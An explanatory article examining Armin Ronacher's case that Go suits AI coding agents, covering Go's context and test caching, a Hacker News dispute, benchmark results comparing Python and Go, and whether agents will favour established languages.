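Go has a standard way to carry information through a program, called a context, which is unrelated to a model's context window. For example, when a server receives a request from a signed-in user, the first function can put the user's name in the context and pass the context to the next function, which passes it on in turn. Python has a similar feature, but the values don't appear in the calls between functions. In Go the context appears in each call, so an agent reading the code can work out how to get a value to a distant part of the program.

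Go also caches test results. After changing one part of a project, an agent can run the full test suite and Go will rerun only the tests that the change could affect, so the agent doesn't have to work out which ones matter. Ronacher found that agents working in Rust sometimes failed because they misunderstood how to use `cargo test`, the command that runs the tests.

His third reason is that Go is simple. Rob Pike, one of its designers, described it as suitable for developers who aren't equipped to handle a complex language, and Ronacher thinks it suits agents for the same reason.

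Go's interfaces are simple too. An interface lists what a piece of code must be able to do. For example, a function might accept anything that has a `Send` method. An email service with a matching `Send` method qualifies automatically in Go, whereas in Java the programmer must also declare that the service implements the interface, which an agent could forget to do.

Finally, Go has the stability that Ronacher looks for in any language or library. Applied Go's *The Best Language for AI-Assisted Coding Is…* notes that code written for Go 1.0 still compiles with Go 1.26, with very few exceptions. Applied Go teaches the language and isn't neutral about it, but this claim is easy to check.

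Ronacher, who created the Python web framework Flask, first chose Python for working with agents, but he found that they struggled with its hidden behaviour. For example, when a test has an input named `database`, the popular testing program pytest looks for a function with that name and passes its result to the test. The function may be in a file the agent hasn't opened.

Ronacher's agents also made mistakes with asynchronous code, which lets a program do other work while it waits for a database reply, for example. They sometimes used the wrong event loop, which is the part of the program that coordinates these tasks. Such errors appear only when the program runs, and he found that the agents often had trouble fixing them even after several attempts.

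Ronacher's last complaint is about how long Python keeps the agent waiting, not how fast the finished program runs. Agents tend to start many small test scripts, and Python may have to load the whole application each time.

He was less sure about the frontend, the part of a website that runs in the browser. One of his libraries used file names with dollar signs, such as `$param.tsx`. The terminal treats a dollar sign as the start of a variable, so the agent often edited a file called `.tsx` instead.

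### The dispute over context

Ronacher joined the Hacker News discussion of *Agentic Coding Recommendations* under the name the_mitsuhiko. A user named haiku2077 objected to his praise for Go's context, writing that programmers should use it only for tracing data, which records a request's path through a system, and should pass everything else to functions as ordinary inputs.

Ronacher replied that he was no expert in Go. He was storing database connections, settings and caches in the context, as the libraries he used commonly did. haiku2077 answered that this gave up a lot of type safety (the compiler's ability to catch a value of the wrong kind) and made it hard to see what data a function used. Ronacher accepted that the second point might be true but didn't see how he lost type safety, since each value came out of the context with the right type.

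These two lines of Go show the difference:

```go
db := ctx.Value(dbKey).(*sql.DB)
func createUser(db *sql.DB, name string) error
```

The first line fetches a database connection from the context, and `.(*sql.DB)` asserts that the value is a database connection. If nobody put one there, the program still compiles but crashes at this line. The second line begins a function that takes the connection as an input. If an agent leaves the connection out of a call, the program fails to compile, and the error message gives the location of the faulty call.

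Ronacher is right that the value has the correct type once the first line succeeds. A context also lets each test use its own database without disturbing the others, as he says, but so does an ordinary input. haiku2077 is right that the compiler can't check what a context contains. By Ronacher's own standards, the second line is better for an agent because it gives an early, clear error and shows what the function needs.

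physicles agreed with haiku2077 and gave the example of chromedp, a Go library for controlling the Chrome browser. Most of its functions take a context, but they work only with one that chromedp has created, and a programmer has to know this.

In *A Language For Agents*, Ronacher acknowledged part of the problem, warning that a value passed implicitly may turn out to be missing. But he thought that passing everything by hand was tedious for people and agents, and that both would take bad shortcuts. He had experimented with a compromise in which a function declares that it needs, say, the current time, and a formatting program adds the same declaration to every function that calls it. A test can then supply a fixed time, and the agent can see from the error messages what else is missing.

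### Good results in other languages

chuckadams thought the recommendation showed Ronacher's biases more than anything else. One setup's trouble with `cargo test` said little about Rust in general. Junie, a coding agent from JetBrains, couldn't run chuckadams's PHP tests with its own built-in tool either, so chuckadams wrote a short script for it to use instead. This is the kind of fix Ronacher himself recommends, and it would probably work for `cargo test` as well.

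Others preferred Rust to Python. GardenLetter27 trusted agents more with Rust because its checking tools find more mistakes before the program runs. diggan also got better results with Rust, but only when the agent could run the compiler and read its error messages. Some weaker models followed the compiler's suggestions even when those suggestions were wrong. redman25 noticed that agents tended to overcomplicate Rust code, which is a point in favour of a simpler language.

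bluehatbrit had given Claude a new project in Elixir, a much less common language, and it had no problems. Meanwhile andnand, who was working on a large Go project with GitHub Copilot, found the results "abysmal at everything other than tests". Copilot was running older or smaller models than Ronacher's, so this isn't a fair test of Go, but few of the comments compare like with like.

linguistbreaker suggested using the language you know best, since you'll be able to spot the model's mistakes. This is sensible advice for anyone who reviews the agent's code. It also makes Ronacher's preference for Go more striking, because he knew Python far better.

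Another commenter, who had agents working around the clock in Rust, Python and PHP, disagreed that Go was special. Ronacher replied that he had done only a basic evaluation, and that he got results he was happy with sooner in Go than in Rust or Python. PHP had done as well as Go, he said, but didn't suit the problem he was working on.

In his note on *Agentic Coding Recommendations*, Willison linked the excellent results with Go to Ronacher's work to make his linters, tests, logs and servers accessible to the agent. Ronacher doesn't say whether he put as much work into his Python or Rust tools. If he put in less, his comparison would have favoured Go for reasons unrelated to the language.

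### What the tests show

The best comparison on a new project is *Which Programming Language Is Best for Claude Code?* by Endoh, a developer of the Ruby language. In March 2026, Endoh had Claude Code build a small version of Git and then add more commands to it. Claude Code did this 20 times in each of 13 languages, and in Python and Ruby it did another 20 runs with a strict type checker.

Ruby was cheapest, at an average of $0.36. Python cost $0.38 and took 75 seconds, Go cost $0.50 and took 102 seconds, and TypeScript cost $0.62. Nearly every run passed its tests, so the languages differed mainly in speed and cost. Python's relative lead over Go shrank when the agent was adding to its existing code, but Python was still faster, at 42 seconds against 54.

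Endoh warns readers about a possible bias towards Ruby. The programs were also only a few hundred lines long and used no outside libraries, so two of the main problems Ronacher complains about could not arise. There was no large Python application to load and no library that might have changed since the model's training.

Wu, Anderson and Guha (2026), in *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*, gave five models programming problems in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml and controlled for problem difficulty. The number of tokens could vary greatly by language, and the pattern was consistent across models. So the choice of language can affect cost, but they didn't test Go.

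Most other tests use existing projects. *ABC-Bench* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to Ronacher's recommendation because it tests only backends. The researchers removed a working feature from an open-source server project, asked an agent to restore it, then started the server and sent it real requests. In 92 of the 224 tasks, the agent also had to set up the server's environment.

*Multi-SWE-bench* (2025), published two months before Ronacher's post, has models fix reported problems. *APEX-SWE* (2026) includes 100 debugging tasks, and *LoLBench* (2026) has agents make large changes to big software systems.

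| Test | Whose result | Solved in Python | Solved in Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Multi-SWE-bench* | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 44.6% | 5.8% |
| Yang and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.3% | 75.9% |
| Yang and colleagues | GPT-5 | 30.0% | 56.9% |
| *APEX-SWE* | Average of the models | 27.3% | 20.4% |
| *LoLBench* | Best agent in each language | 32.0% | 11.1–14.3% |

Go did better than Python only in the backend test. That gives Ronacher's advice some support, but judging from the percentages, only about ten of the 224 tasks were in Python. With so few, one unusually hard project could change the result.

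The other tests don't show that Python is better, either. They use different projects and tasks for each language, so a low score may only mean that the tasks were harder. The rankings also contradict one another. *RepoLaunch* (2026) found Java the easiest and Rust the hardest, but in *LoLBench* the average agent got 46.3% of the relevant tests to pass in Rust and only 6.0% in Java.

The coding tool a model runs in can make as much difference as the programming language. In the same test, Claude Opus 5 solved 32.0% of the Python tasks in Claude Code and 8.0% in OpenCode.

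Some comparisons were also flawed because agents could look up the correct fixes. In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) found that the projects' history still contained these fixes in a popular set of 300 repair tasks, of which 42 are in Go according to SWE-bench. After they removed the fixes, Claude Opus 4.7's success rate fell by 8 percentage points. Their Python tasks, which came from another set, didn't have this problem.

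None of these tests had the same agent build the same sizeable backend in both Go and Python. Ronacher's recommendation may well be right for his own project, but there isn't good evidence that it holds for backends in general.

### Towards new languages

By February 2026 Ronacher's preferences had shifted somewhat, but *A Language For Agents* still praised Go. Go code that uses something from another package almost always includes the package's name, so an agent sees `context.Context` instead of just `Context` and knows where to look. Go also forbids circular dependencies between packages, which makes it easier to work out what needs retesting after a change, and it caches test results.

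But he now routinely used JavaScript where he would once have used Python, because the agent did much better with TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with declared types. He again gave no figures. He also mentioned that TypeScript code can often run even when it fails its type checks, so an agent may wrongly conclude that nothing is wrong.

*Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) gives his preference some support. At the one company it examined, fixes made up 48.4% of saved code changes in Python and 41.7% in TypeScript with Claude Opus, a difference that could easily be chance with only 143 changes. After the company switched to a weaker model on its own machines, the shares rose to 86.8% and 63.3%. The study's explanation is that type checks caught some of the weaker model's mistakes before they needed a separate fix. However, TypeScript cost more than Python in Endoh's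 test, and no agent solved any TypeScript task in *LoLBench*.

Ronacher's larger change of mind was about new languages. In the Hacker News thread, yuri91 had worried that agents would push everyone towards Go and Tailwind, and that no new language or library could ever compete. bluefirebrand explained that this might happen because programmers would avoid languages that models can't write well, so nobody would write the code needed to train models on them.

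furyofantares disagreed, having seen a model write excellent code for a private C# framework that couldn't have been in its training data. The model had picked up the framework from the rest of the project. fhd2 offered to bet that people would be talking about a "programming language for agents" within six months.

Ronacher had at first thought, like the reader yuri91, that the huge amount of existing code would keep today's languages in place, but he now expected the opposite. A new language used to need many libraries before anyone would adopt it, but now an agent can translate a missing library from another language. He had recently had one write an Ethernet driver in JavaScript, with versions already available in Rust, C and Go.

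Ronacher agreed that agents do dramatically better in languages they saw in training, but he didn't think training data was the only factor. Agents could manage Zig, which was rare in the training data and changed quickly, if he pointed them to the right documentation. They struggled with Swift, even though it was common in the data, because the tools for building Apple apps were so painful. His ideal language would have types written out in full, few macros (code that generates other code) and one command the agent could run to check whether everything works. It would also use brackets instead of Python's indentation, a preference he said pained him as a Python developer.

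Some evidence suggests that agents can cope with unfamiliar programming languages. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) tested six agents on deliberately strange languages, including one called Shakespeare. The agents adapted by writing programs that produce other programs, a technique called metaprogramming.

In *ProgramBench* (2026), agents rebuilt existing programs from scratch in a language of their choice, and they chose Python in 36% of runs. When the researchers barred them from using a program's original language, the share rose to 51%. An agent will probably use a new language if the programmer asks for it, but will often choose Python if the programmer has no preference. So yuri91 was probably right that agents favour established languages, though they don't seem to favour Go.

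### The wider reception

An early copy of the Hacker News discussion of *Agentic Coding Recommendations* has 196 comments, many about whether coding agents are useful. One commenter, darkxanthos, said he had become "silly productive" with an agent, which had fixed 38 errors from a Python type checker while he talked with his wife for 15 minutes. Another, ajdidbdbsgs, wondered why such errors had been taking much time in the first place.

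namaria had tried several agents and found that they could produce boilerplate, the routine code that many projects share, which ordinary commands could already generate in seconds. Then they got stuck on a simple bug and kept switching between two broken versions.

Ronacher's post links to a recording of him using Claude Code to work on an open-source library. One commenter had been asking to see a respected engineer use an agent on a serious project, but was unimpressed by the recording. To the commenter, the agent seemed to take longer than a person would, and someone who already understood the problem perfectly had to correct its plan.

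Cost was another complaint. tonnydourado thought $100 or $200 a month was far too much to try something so unproven. Others pointed out that Claude Code also had a $20 plan. BeetleB used Aider, an open-source coding assistant, paid by the token and had spent less than $6 on a fairly large tool with over 100 tests. Ronacher hadn't given Aider a proper try because he found it too expensive compared with Claude Code. Both may be right, since BeetleB kept each request small, while Ronacher let his agent work through whole jobs for a flat fee.

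Willison had no such reservations about the post. He wrote that it contained "a ton of actionable advice" on using Claude Code.
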